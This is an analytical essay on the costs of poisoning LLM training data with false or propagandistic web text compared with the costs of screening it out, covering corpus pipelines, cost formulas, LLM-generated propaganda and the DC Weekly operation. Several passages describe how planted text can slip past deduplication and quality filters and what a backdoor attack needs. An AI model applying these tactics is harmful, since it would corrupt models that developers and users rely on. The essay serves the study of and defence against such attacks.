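# The cost of planting false text in AI training data and the cost of screening it out

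## How web text becomes training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a body of text called a training corpus. The largest part of most corpora comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. This makes data poisoning possible, which means putting text into a training corpus to change what the trained model does. Developers screen the text they collect, but screening costs money and throws out good pages along with bad ones. Whether planting false text is cheaper than keeping it out depends first on how a web page gets from a server into a model.

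### Pretraining and post-training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The penalty for a poor guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that follows. It is 4.6 for a probability of 1% and 0.7 for 50%. The training software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. The penalty does not depend on whether the text is true, so if enough pages say that a bridge opened in 1931, the model will come to predict "1931", whatever the real year.

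Each adjustment during training is tiny, and larger models need more text. A common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs about 10 trillion tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *Olmo 3*, the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, that repeating a document more than a handful of times brings rapidly diminishing returns. Curated collections don't hold enough text either. In the pool for Dolma 3, the corpus used to train those models, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 3.7 billion tokens and web pages supply 8.1 trillion.

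Olmo 3 trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in this first stage. The AI company Reflection used 23.8 trillion for its Beam model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need more than 100,000 years to finish the Beam corpus, which rules out having people read a corpus before training.

A pretrained model mainly continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. Olmo 3 was post-trained first on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards successful attempts. Between pretraining and post-training, it also went through a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of cleaner, more specialised text. Developers write or assemble much of the post-training data themselves or generate it with other models,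 so an outsider who publishes text on a website is more likely to get it into the pretraining data than the post-training data.

### From web page to corpus

Before a post about pruning roses on a small gardening blog can reach a model, it must get into a crawl, a bulk copy of web pages made by an automated program. The best-known public crawl is Common Crawl, which has run since 2007 and now publishes a release every month. Common Crawl put the November 2026 release at 2.2 billion pages. Much of each release comes from addresses the crawler has visited before. Only 479 million of the 2.1 billion pages in the June 2026 release came from new addresses, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Open corpora come almost entirely from this archive. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*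 that it supplies 97% of the available documents in Dolma 3. It also supplies all of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token corpus from the AI company Hugging Face.

If the crawler never fetches the rose post, no later filter can recover it, as Paris (2026) observes in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*. The crawler can also fetch a page but miss its text. Common Crawl's program downloads a page's raw code without running the scripts in it, so if a site loads its articles by script, the archived page lacks the article. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an audit published in April 2026 by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes this happening to Glassbridge, a network of sites that distributes Chinese state media. Spot checks of the network's archived pages found no article text.

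Extraction software next strips out menus, advertisements and footers and keeps the main text. Common Crawl offers text that has already been extracted, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that small models performed better when trained on text the researchers had extracted themselves.

Next, software applies rules that don't require understanding the text. In Dolma 3, a blocklist removes addresses that point to spam and adult content. Length rules, which drop very short and very long documents, removed 40% of the pool. Rules against too many symbols or too few letters removed another 22%, and rules against internal repetition removed 13%. The software also cuts stock lines such as "items in cart". A language filter estimates the probability that a document is in English and discards the document if the estimate is below 0.65. The pass over all 252.6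 billion documents cost about $11,300 in rented computing.

The share of text that each step removes depends heavily on the order of the steps. Only about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl meet FineWeb's threshold for English, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes FineWeb's multilingual successor. Dolma 3's language filter ran near the end and removed only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because earlier rules had already removed most of the non-English text.

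To deduplicate the text, the Dolma 3 team removed exact copies first and then near-copies. To find near-copies, software splits each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens. It divides the number of runs that two documents share by the total number of distinct runs across the two, and marks them as duplicates if the result is about 0.8 or more. The team kept the most recently crawled version from each group of duplicates, so if the rose blogger revises a paragraph, or someone slips a falsehood into an established page, the new version usually replaces the old one.

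FineWeb removes duplicates only within each Common Crawl snapshot, because Penedo and colleagues found that deduplicating across the whole corpus brought little benefit. A page captured in twelve snapshots can therefore appear twelve times. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from the FineWeb corpora; removing copies across the corpora would leave 58 million. How often a text appears in training data can thus depend on a deduplication choice that had nothing to do with its content.

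If the rose post is still in the data, it now gets a quality score. The Dolma 3 classifier learned what good text looks like from chatbot conversations and answers from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and what bad text looks like from a sample of general web text. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a helpful explanation. Ettinger and colleagues used these scores to sample pages within each topic, dropping the lowest-scoring pages and including the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. In *CuraWeb*, which describes a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) score documents on nine qualities, which include coherence and educational value but not factual accuracy.

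As a last step, developers have another model rewrite some of the text. For midtraining, the Olmo team had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and had a Qwen model rewrite mathematical web pages. Rewriting may leave a false claim intact and can even improve its phrasing.

### How much a pipeline keeps

For the web portion of Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues give these counts:

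| Point in the pipeline | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Captured by Common Crawl, 2013 to 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After the rules and the English filter | 38.7 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The cleaned pool holds 3.8% of the captured documents and the final mix about 1.2%. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) reports a similar drop in a pipeline for European Portuguese, from 3.44 billion entries after the address filter to 148 million. These percentages understate a single text's chance of being kept, because they count duplicate copies as rejections. A page that the crawler captured thirty times and the developer kept once counts as 29 rejections. Deduplication does not remove a text that exists in only one copy. If such a text passed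 the rules at the average rate of 15% and the sampling at the average rate of 33%, its chance of reaching the final mix would be roughly 5%.

A page's chance of surviving filtering also depends on who sets the rules. Li, Zhou and colleagues kept 87% of 39.1 billion documents with rules they had loosened to protect technical writing; the traditional rules would have kept 33%. In a sample of raw pages from 2026 that had passed language identification, 33% survived FineWeb's filters and 47% survived those of C4, an older corpus, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026). Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that about 4% of the planted comments actually posted on other people's pages would survive, or 0.13% of all attempts, including those on the many pages without a comment section.

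All these figures come from developers who publish them. The leading laboratories do not disclose their pipelines, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own crawlers. Reflection gives token counts for each stage of Beam's English web data, which shrank from 100.8 trillion to 6.7 trillion after exact copies were removed, but it keeps its page parser proprietary and does not name the models that judged quality. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on another such pipeline, describes the existing pipelines for Common Crawl as largely similar in core design, differing mainly in how aggressively they filter. This similarity is a fair reason to treat one open pipeline as representative of another, but a weaker reason to generalize to closed pipelines, which may use licensed text or apply screens that nobody outside has seen.

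### Learned text and retrieved text

A chatbot can also use web pages that its model was never trained on. In retrieval, software searches for pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with the question. These pages can influence the answer considerably. When Li, Haider and colleagues gave models a country's state media coverage of territorial disputes, the answers shifted toward that country's claims.

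An operator who discovers a bad source can block its domain, and later answers won't use it. Text that a model has already learned from can't be deleted this way, because its effect lies in parameters that also carry everything else the model has learned. DFRLab calls a full and expensive retraining the only fix. That may be too strong, since developers can train a model further or filter its output, but neither step undoes the original training on the text.

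In January 2023 the Russian state outlet RT published an article advancing the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the article's opening sentence to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model without post-training, the model produced the rest almost word for word. The same method recovered nothing from "Reliable Russian News", a site belonging to the Russian influence operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Being in the crawl was evidently not enough for the model to reproduce a page. This does not prove that Meta's filters removed the site's pages, because a model can absorb a claim without being able to recite the article.

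Web text also takes a long time to reach a model through training. Dolma 3's web text ends in December 2024, and the models trained on it appeared almost a year later. In the meantime, a model that searches the web could already retrieve a newly published page and use it in an answer.

### False, machine-written, propagandistic and planted text

Whether text is false depends on its content, regardless of who wrote it. In spring 2026, Common Crawl announced on its blog that it would start reporting the size of its archive in nibbles, or half-bytes, because it feared the unit might fall out of use. The next release was still measured in tebibytes. The post was evidently a joke, and by all appearances a person wrote it. It is also false text in good English on a reputable site, and it correctly converts the archive's size into nibbles.

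*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was highest, at 27.5%, among the least-linked sites, which belong largely to small businesses, local organisations and private individuals. These figures don't measure how much of the web is false, because AI-written text can be accurate. For example, a roofer might have a chatbot write a page that correctly lists his services and opening hours. Developers also generate text deliberately. The Olmo team had a model write millions of questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, and these are accurate wherever the passage is right and the model followed it.

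Propaganda aims to win people over to a government or a cause, and it can use facts to do so. In 2023, for example, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN issued a press release for a real documentary it had made on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War, timed to coincide with President Biden's Summit for Democracy. Llama reproduced this release almost verbatim too. State funding alone does not show that an outlet publishes propaganda, and Li, Haider and colleagues separate editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC from state-controlled outlets such as RT. Both kinds together made up 0.19% of English FineWeb pages in 2025.

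Planted text is text that someone publishes so that it will enter a training corpus. A planted document is planted text that is false. DFRLab judges that getting text into training data is almost certainly the purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, uses the term LLM grooming for publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models will learn it or retrieve it. Poison Fountain, a project of anti-AI activists, publishes text to damage models rather than to spread propaganda. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports an audit of 158 Poison Fountain text documents, in which the auditors classed 70% as defective and found none of the faults they were counting in the rest.

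A tool that detects one of these properties is little help in detecting the others. A perfect detector of machine writing would reject the roofer's page but accept the nibbles announcement, and a blocklist of state outlets would exclude RT but not Poison Fountain.

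## The argument that false text is cheaper to make than to screen out

### Brandolini's law

In January 2013 Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, wrote on Twitter that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. He had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before watching a talk show on which the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attacked each other. The remark, now called Brandolini's law, became popular after a picture of a talk he gave in May 2014 appeared on Twitter, according to *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on a statistics blog.

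Jeff Yates, a disinformation journalist at Radio-Canada, spent three days fact-checking a COVID-19 video that a pineapple importer had made in 15 minutes. At eight hours a day, the check took almost a hundred times as long as making the video. But those three days included phoning experts, transcribing the interviews and writing an article that people would want to read. A developer screening a training corpus only has to decide whether to keep each page.

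Brandolini did not specify what counts as energy, who spends it, or what counts as a refutation. Effectiviology's *Brandolini's Law*, a newsletter article, treats the law as a generalisation with exceptions and offers a weaker version, that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. Whether checking takes more effort than producing also depends on the task. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI can learn, points out that a sudoku is slow to solve and quick to check, while the statements in an essay can take longer to check than to write. Preparation can make checking faster, since anyone with the answer key can mark a competition problem in seconds. Similarly, once a developer has established that a claim is false, they can search for it on thousands of other pages, as long as the wording stays recognisable.

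Chatbots have made ordinary disputes worse. *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, a software engineer's essay, describes colleagues who paste a careful rebuttal into a chatbot and ask it to defend their original point, so that the person refuting them has to start again. Screening avoids this back-and-forth because a developer can drop a page without telling whoever wrote it. But an attacker can still test a draft before posting it, and Graf and colleagues assume one who does so with publicly released filters.

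### Six premises

Applied to training data, Brandolini's law is one part of a longer argument:

1. A persuasive false document costs almost nothing to write.
2. Enough such documents reach the training corpus.
3. A few of them are enough to change a model's answers.
4. Someone gains enough from the change to try.
5. Screening costs more than writing.
6. The gap between the two costs is widening.

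The conclusion is that defence cannot keep pace.

Different authors have argued for different parts of this. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of writing a fake 200-word document at one to four cents with an OpenAI model of the time. Graf and colleagues combine the second and third premises. They start from an earlier finding that 250 documents can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, and estimate how many web pages an attacker would have to target to get that many documents into a corpus. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assert the last two premises in *VEX-Bench*, a benchmark of how hard machine-written misinformation is to check. They describe a "growing asymmetry" and put the cost of checking at 3 to 169 times the cost of writing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build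 a similar gap into an economic model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification*, explains why false text might remain easier to make than to screen out, using scientific papers as the case. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from ever reaching a reviewer. AI has made papers much easier to write without making them comparably easier to check. Ma doubts that better AI alone will restore the balance, because a better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to work through each of them. Every reader who wants to verify a paper also has to repeat the work. This last point is weaker for training data, since anyone who trains on a published corpus such as Dolma 3 doesn't have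 to repeat its screening.

The economist Cunningham (2023), in *The Influence of AI on Content Moderation and Communication*, predicted the opposite trend on online platforms, where content that breaks the rules would become rarer because automatic classifiers were approaching human performance. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, adds that language models may turn out to be relatively better at judging text than at writing it. But Cunningham distinguishes properties that human judgment settles, such as whether a joke is funny, from properties that depend on facts about the world, which remain expensive to verify. A wrong opening date for a bridge is an error of the second kind, because a reader can't detect it from the text alone.

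Even if all six premises are true, they are not enough to establish the conclusion. Banks buy vaults even though a vault costs far more than a burglar's drill. Whether defenders can keep pace with attackers depends on the total cost of a successful attack, the cost of preventing one, and how much each side can afford.

### What each side pays

The attacker's cost is:

**F + (n/p)(g + d)**

F is the fixed cost of things like software and, for some attackers, a custom model. The attacker pays it once, regardless of the number of documents. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that training a model from scratch for one short campaign can make each text expensive. If the attacker reuses the model for enough campaigns, the cost per text falls towards the price of the electricity used to generate it.

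An attacker needs n/p attempts on average, where n is the number of planted documents the finished corpus must contain to have the desired effect, and p, the inclusion probability, is the chance that an attempt to plant a text gets it into that corpus. Graf and colleagues' figures of 250 documents and 0.13% give about 192,000 attempts, or roughly 6,300 if only comments that get posted count as attempts. Either count works, provided that the cost per attempt uses the same definition of an attempt. The attempts may also fail together. If they all sit on one domain and the developer blocks it, none of them survives.

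The cost of writing one document, including discarded drafts, is g. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) estimates that propagandists who review a model's output by hand save money if more than a quarter of it is usable. Labour is still most of their content cost, so g can be mostly wages. The formula counts g for every attempt, which overstates the cost for an attacker who pastes the same comment onto many pages. Deduplication may not catch these copies, because it compares whole documents and the surrounding pages differ.

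Placing one document costs d, which covers web hosting, accounts and getting past spam controls, and may be much larger than g. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) adds up an attacker's costs for a related problem, rigging the votes in crowdsourced fact-checking. There, maintaining the accounts cost orders of magnitude more than training the model or casting the votes. If placement is also by far the largest cost of planting training data, cheaper writing barely lowers the attacker's total.

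The defender's cost is:

**N(s + r·h) + L**

The defender scans N documents and has to pay for every one, although very few of them were planted. Scanning one document automatically costs s. For Dolma 3's rule-based pass, this is about four and a half cents per million documents. By this measure screening is far cheaper than writing, but the rules in that pass do not test whether anything is true.

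Some documents need a closer check by a person or a model that can search the web. The defender sends a share r of documents for this check, and each check costs h. At Dolma 3's scale, sending even one document in a million means about 253,000 checks. An attacker may be able to raise r. Huang and colleagues found that models can write falsehoods that cite real institutions and look especially worth checking, which takes up time fact-checkers could have spent elsewhere.

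L is the value of the good text that the defender loses. It depends on the false-positive rate (the share of good documents that a screen wrongly rejects) and on how easily the defender can replace those documents. The Dolma 3 team left about two thirds of its cleaned web documents out of the final mix, so it would have lost little by rejecting a few more good but ordinary recipe pages. The loss would be greater if a screen rejected the only good pages on a rare disease.

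The defender's formula measures what a screen costs but not how well it works, so a developer who screens nothing has a cost of zero. A screen protects a corpus by lowering p, which forces the attacker to make more attempts. The useful comparison is therefore between the cost a screen adds for the defender and the cost it adds for the attacker. The numbers of attackers and developers also matter, because one screen works against every attacker and one planted document can reach every developer who uses Common Crawl.

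### Four comparisons that disagree

Whether false text is cheaper to make than to screen out depends heavily on which costs are compared, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an attacker needs ten planted documents in the corpus to change one answer, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting a document included. The attacker then needs 1,000 attempts on average. Each attempt costs 10 cents (1 cent to write the document and 9 cents to place it), and the fixed cost is $50, so the attacker pays $150.

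The attacker has a budget of $300 and the defender has $100,000. The defender spends $100 to scan a million documents at a hundredth of a cent each, and $500 to check one in a thousand more closely at 50 cents each. It also loses good text worth $400, which brings the total to $1,000. After screening, 100,000 documents remain in the corpus. The screen reduces the share of planted documents that survive from 4% to 1%, and the number of answers they change from four to one.

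| Comparison | Attacker | Defender | Who is better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per document, written or closely checked | 1 cent | 50 cents | Attacker |
| Cost per document that survives into the corpus | $15 | 1 cent | Defender |
| Cost per answer changed, or per change prevented | $150 | $333 | Attacker |
| Total cost as a share of budget | 50% | 1% | Defender |

Brandolini's law concerns the top row, which leaves out how many documents are removed, how many the attacker needs, and how few the defender has to check closely. If the defender used the automatic scan instead of the close check, the result would reverse, because scanning a document costs a hundredth of what the attacker pays to write one.

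The cost per changed answer comes closest to measuring what both sides care about, but it depends heavily on the number of attackers. If ten attackers mount the same attack on ten different subjects, the same screen prevents 30 changes at about $33 each, and the comparison favors the defender. The budget comparison shows that the defender can afford the screen, but one answer still changes, so it doesn't show that the screen is good enough.

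The example also shows how little the price of writing can matter. If writing became free, the attacker's bill would fall from $150 to $140. If the defender halved the inclusion probability, the bill would rise to $250.

### Keeping a random 1% of the web

If a corpus builder keeps a random 1% of web pages and discards the rest, each planted document is a hundred times less likely to reach the corpus. An attacker who needs ten of them there must then write and place a hundred times as many. In the example above, this raises the attacker's cost from $150 to $10,050, even though the builder hasn't checked any pages.

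The loss of good text is severe. One percent of the web text in Dolma 3's pool is 81 billion tokens, which is enough to train a model of about 4 billion parameters by the usual rule of thumb. The draw must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows which pages the builder will keep can target those.

Training on a random draw from the corpus forces an attacker to write more only if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. If planted documents must instead make up a certain share of the corpus, such as one ten-thousandth, the attacker doesn't have to write any more, because the draw shrinks the honest and planted text in the same proportion. In the backdoor result that Graf and colleagues cite, 250 documents were enough regardless of the size of the model or its corpus, which suggests that backdoors need a fixed number. Other kinds of influence may depend on the share.

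*Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes a way to use random sampling to protect classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The method trains many classifiers, each on its own random subsample of the data, and chooses the category that gets the most votes. When the subsamples are small, most of them contain none of the few planted examples. Even if no one identifies the planted examples, they provably cannot change the winning category as long as their number stays below a threshold, which depends on how far the winner leads the runner-up.

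The builder in the thought experiment selects text without verifying it. Verifying a text means finding out whether it is true, while selecting can use any criterion, including chance. The premise that screening costs more than writing is most plausible when screening means verifying, but developers mostly select. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, the filters kept 7.2% of extracted pages with natural comments and 5.5% of those with planted ones, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. At that rate, an attacker would need about 18 extracted pages with planted comments to get one through, even though the filters never check whether a comment is true.

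A filter reduces the planted share of a corpus only if it rejects planted pages more often than honest ones, so it has to use some trait that attackers can't fake cheaply. Ma argues that competent prose used to be such a trait. Cunningham describes a reader who can observe only the sum of a text's quality and its polish. Once a model can polish anything, the sum is a weaker guide to quality, and the reader relies more on the author's reputation. Classifiers that score pages higher for resembling a helpful explanation have the same weakness. A long publishing record is harder to fake than good prose, though an attacker can sometimes buy an expired domain that already has one.

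## What it costs to write a persuasive false document

The argument's first premise is that a persuasive false document costs almost nothing to write. Until recently, most of the cost was wages. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, by Georgetown University researcher Micah Musser, estimates how much a language model would reduce that cost for short posts such as tweets.

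### Wages and output

If a writer earns w dollars an hour and produces L posts an hour, each post costs w/L dollars. Musser took both numbers from press reports on Russian operations. The Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg organisation behind many of the fake American accounts of 2016, and a later group, Cyber Front Z, offered between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour. The agency expected five or six tweets an hour from people running Twitter accounts, and Cyber Front Z expected 200 comments a shift, or 20 to 25 an hour. A post could therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91. Drawing wages and output at random from these ranges gives an average of 44 cents.

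An unsupervised model is far cheaper. At 2023 prices, generating a 40-token post cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents. The upper figure allows for propagandists who run a model on their own machines. But Musser expected most campaigns to have a person read each post before publishing it, and so modelled a team in which the model drafts posts and a person approves or lightly edits them.

Two more quantities determine what such a team costs. The first, α, is how many times faster a person can prompt the model and review a draft than write a post from scratch. The other is the share of drafts that are good enough to use. Musser calls this share p, but p already stands for the inclusion probability, so u is a safer letter. Reviewing a draft costs w/(αL), generating it costs c, and the team goes through 1/u drafts on average for each one it can use. The team is cheaper than a human author when:

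**(w/(αL) + c) / u < w/L**

At the middle of each range, labor costs $5.47 an hour, a writer produces 15 posts an hour, reviewing is six times as fast as writing, and generating a draft costs one cent. A handwritten post then costs 36 cents. A draft costs 6 cents to review and 1 cent to generate, so the team breaks even when about one draft in five is usable. Over 10,000 random draws from the ranges, the average break-even point was one in four, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Most of that spread comes from α, for which Musser had to borrow figures from studies of programmers who use code-completion tools.

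If three drafts in four are usable, the cost per post falls by about two thirds, which saves roughly $3 million over ten million tweets, with an interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. The most reliable models save up to 70%. Three in four was a realistic rate even for GPT-3, a model from 2020. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, it wrote 18 articles arguing for set propaganda claims, and only two missed the point. Ten million tweets is also a realistic number. Musser estimates from Twitter's data releases that accounts linked to Serbia and those linked to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million by the end of 2021.

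### Monitored models and open ones

A company that sells access to a model can check its customers' outputs for propaganda and close the accounts that produce it. Musser assumed that getting round each closure takes a worker half an hour to two hours, at an average cost of about $7. If the only alternative is writing by hand and three in four of the model's drafts are usable, the propagandist would give up on the model once the company caught about 4% of outputs. According to a companion post from CSET, Musser's research centre at Georgetown, a 10% rate could eliminate the savings but would be extremely hard to achieve.

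Monitoring is much less effective once the propagandist can download a model and run it privately. Suppose the best open model performs nine tenths as well as the monitored one, and both produce usable text more than half the time. Even ideal monitoring then adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a ten-million-tweet campaign, because a propagandist facing higher costs will switch to the open model. Musser estimates that adapting an open model to the task costs $600. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would pay off only beyond about 410 million posts.

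These results are based on a handful of reports from one country and on the assumption that propagandists look for the cheapest method. Musser doubts that they always do. Analysts in the 2010s predicted many Russian deepfake videos, but these remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. An easy tool may attract more propagandists than a cheap one that takes some skill to set up.

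### A 1,000-token article at late-2026 prices

A planted document may be much longer than a tweet. Suppose an attacker wants an article of 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, and sends the model a 500-token prompt containing the false claim and instructions on style. Companies charge more per token for the text a model writes than for the text it reads.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model that anyone may download and use commercially, is at the cheap end. LLMReference's *DeepSeek V4.1 Models by DeepSeek* (2026) lists DeepSeek's own service at 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. These off-peak prices double during office hours in Beijing, according to a Chinese news report, 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek官宣调整flash系列模型定价* (2026). Google charges 25 cents and $1.50 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, or half that for requests submitted in batches. At the top end, Anthropic's *Introducing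 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. The price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same prices for OpenAI's flagship.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers may charge for it at the output price, as Google does in its price list. The last column below assumes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per article.

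| Model | Article only | Article with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.07 cents | 0.19 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 cents | 0.46 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | 4.4 cents | 12.4 cents |

Graf and colleagues start from a backdoor result that used 250 documents. Without reasoning, generating 250 articles costs 17 cents with the cheapest of these models and $11 with the most expensive. Their estimates imply that getting that many documents into a corpus would take about 192,000 attempts. If every attempt needed its own article, the total would be about $130 with the cheapest model and $8,400 with the most expensive. At Musser's average rate per token, a human author would cost about $11 for a single article, although that rate is based on tweets and may be a poor guide to longer work.

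Paying a person to read each article before publication costs more than generating it with any of these models. Reading 750 words at 250 words a minute takes three minutes, which costs 27 cents at Musser's middle wage. That is six times the cost of generating the article with a top model and 400 times the cost with the cheap one. The attacker's total cost therefore depends more on whether anyone reviews the text than on which model writes it.

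Propagandists who write for people have good reason to review their posts, since one garbled post can expose an account. Someone who only wants text in a training corpus can skip the review and generate a few extra articles to make up for the bad ones. Musser makes a similar exception for campaigns that aim to distract, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

Developers train models to refuse some requests, which lowers the usable share u. The table does not account for these refusals. Even if a top model refused half the time, an article would cost less than 9 cents without reasoning, and the attacker could use an open model instead. At least one Russian operation had a commercial model rewrite news stories in a more sceptical tone, a request that looks much like ordinary editing.

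### A propaganda site that adopted a language model

DC Weekly posed as an American news site, with invented journalists and a professional-looking template. In December 2023 the BBC, working with Clemson University, exposed it as part of a Russian influence operation. Researchers had already collected nearly everything on the site. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023.

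Until September 20, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from RT and the American site The Gateway Pundit, and sometimes replaced the source's name with their own. From then on, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media. They evidently did not read the results closely. One article contained a line attributing it to GPT-3. Others included model-generated notes that the text took a cynical tone towards NATO or favoured Republicans, as the prompt required.

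After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because output had dropped in the two months before the switch, and a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the rise. They could not rule out that something else changed inside the operation at the same time. A measure of how widely each article's content was spread over 28 topics also rose, from an average of 0.29 to 0.45.

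The model more likely caused the increase by removing a shortage of suitable material than by making writing cheaper. The operators had been copying their articles, which costs even less than generating them. But copying requires articles that already have the right slant, and only a few outlets supply them, whereas a model can give that slant to almost any story. Leaked notes show that the operators also had a model score stories for importance, which presumably saved someone the work of choosing them.

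Rewriting also lets an operator put many versions of the same claim into a training corpus that is screened for near-copies. Screening software would probably catch most of DC Weekly's earlier articles, since their wording was almost identical to the originals. It would be much less likely to catch the later, rewritten ones, because researchers who searched for snippets of them found no matches.

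Most of these articles were there to make DC Weekly look like a working news outlet. The operators placed more than a dozen carefully crafted fictional stories among them, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. In one, President Zelenskyy had bought several luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. Price lists leave out the work of inventing such a story, which may be the largest expense for a propagandist writing for human readers.

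### How far machine-written text moves readers

"Persuasive" usually means that reading the text makes people agree more with a claim. To measure this, Wack and colleagues took ten DC Weekly articles about the war in Ukraine from before the site's switch and ten from after it, and summed up each article's main point in a sentence. They then asked American adults to read an article and rate how much they agreed with its main point, from 1 to 5, and analysed 880 responses.

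Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially above the baseline. The copied ones did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods, with a gap of 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale. The operators had therefore increased their output without a measurable loss of persuasiveness. Because the copied articles came from partisan and state outlets, the comparison does not show how the model would do against a skilled writer hired for the purpose.

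The survey largely repeated the method of *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which compared real covert propaganda with articles GPT-3 wrote to make the same points. In that study, 24% of respondents who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version.

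A rise of about 20 percentage points is large, but people answered straight after reading one article, with nobody arguing the other side. Their answers are little evidence of what they believed a month later. The two experiments are good evidence that machine-written text was nearly as persuasive as ordinary propaganda by 2023. They probably understate what a top model could do in late 2026, because GPT-3 is several generations behind the models in the price table.

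Models can also help propagandists in ways that a single reading does not capture. Stilted English and mistranslated idioms have often exposed foreign operations, and Musser points out that language models rarely make such mistakes. People also tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect), and some campaigns exploit this by posting one message repeatedly from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when a model rewords each copy, so that the repetition is harder to notice.

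### Why a model in training is not persuaded

Experiments on human readers are a poor guide to how a text affects a model trained on it. A person can read an article and decide that the argument is weak or the source dishonest. Pretraining has no such step, because it only trains the model to predict the next token, whether the passage is a careful argument or a bare assertion. A hundred dull pages that each give 1931 as the year a bridge opened would probably change the model's answer more than one moving essay that mentions the date in passing.

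An attacker therefore needs text that passes the filters and makes the trained model likely to repeat the false claim when a user asks about the subject. Users ask the same thing in many ways, so it helps to state the claim plainly and vary the wording. Cheap models can easily write that kind of prose. A top model's article costs 4 cents more and has better rhetoric, but rhetoric matters much less for training a model than for persuading human readers.

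Style still matters somewhat, because a model can learn to associate certain claims with certain kinds of page. If a false date appears only in angry posts about a cover-up, the model may repeat it mainly when the prompt resembles such a post, and give the true date when asked neutrally. The attacker therefore has a reason beyond getting past quality classifiers to write like an encyclopedia or a helpful forum answer.

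Retrieval is a little closer to persuading a human reader. The model has the whole article in its context, often alongside others that contradict it, so the strength of the argument and the apparent reliability of the source may directly affect the answer.

An attacker planting text in training data therefore needs less than the first premise requires. The document only has to be false, clear and good enough to pass the filters, and at late-2026 prices a model can write one for well under a cent.

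### The objection that writing was never the bottleneck

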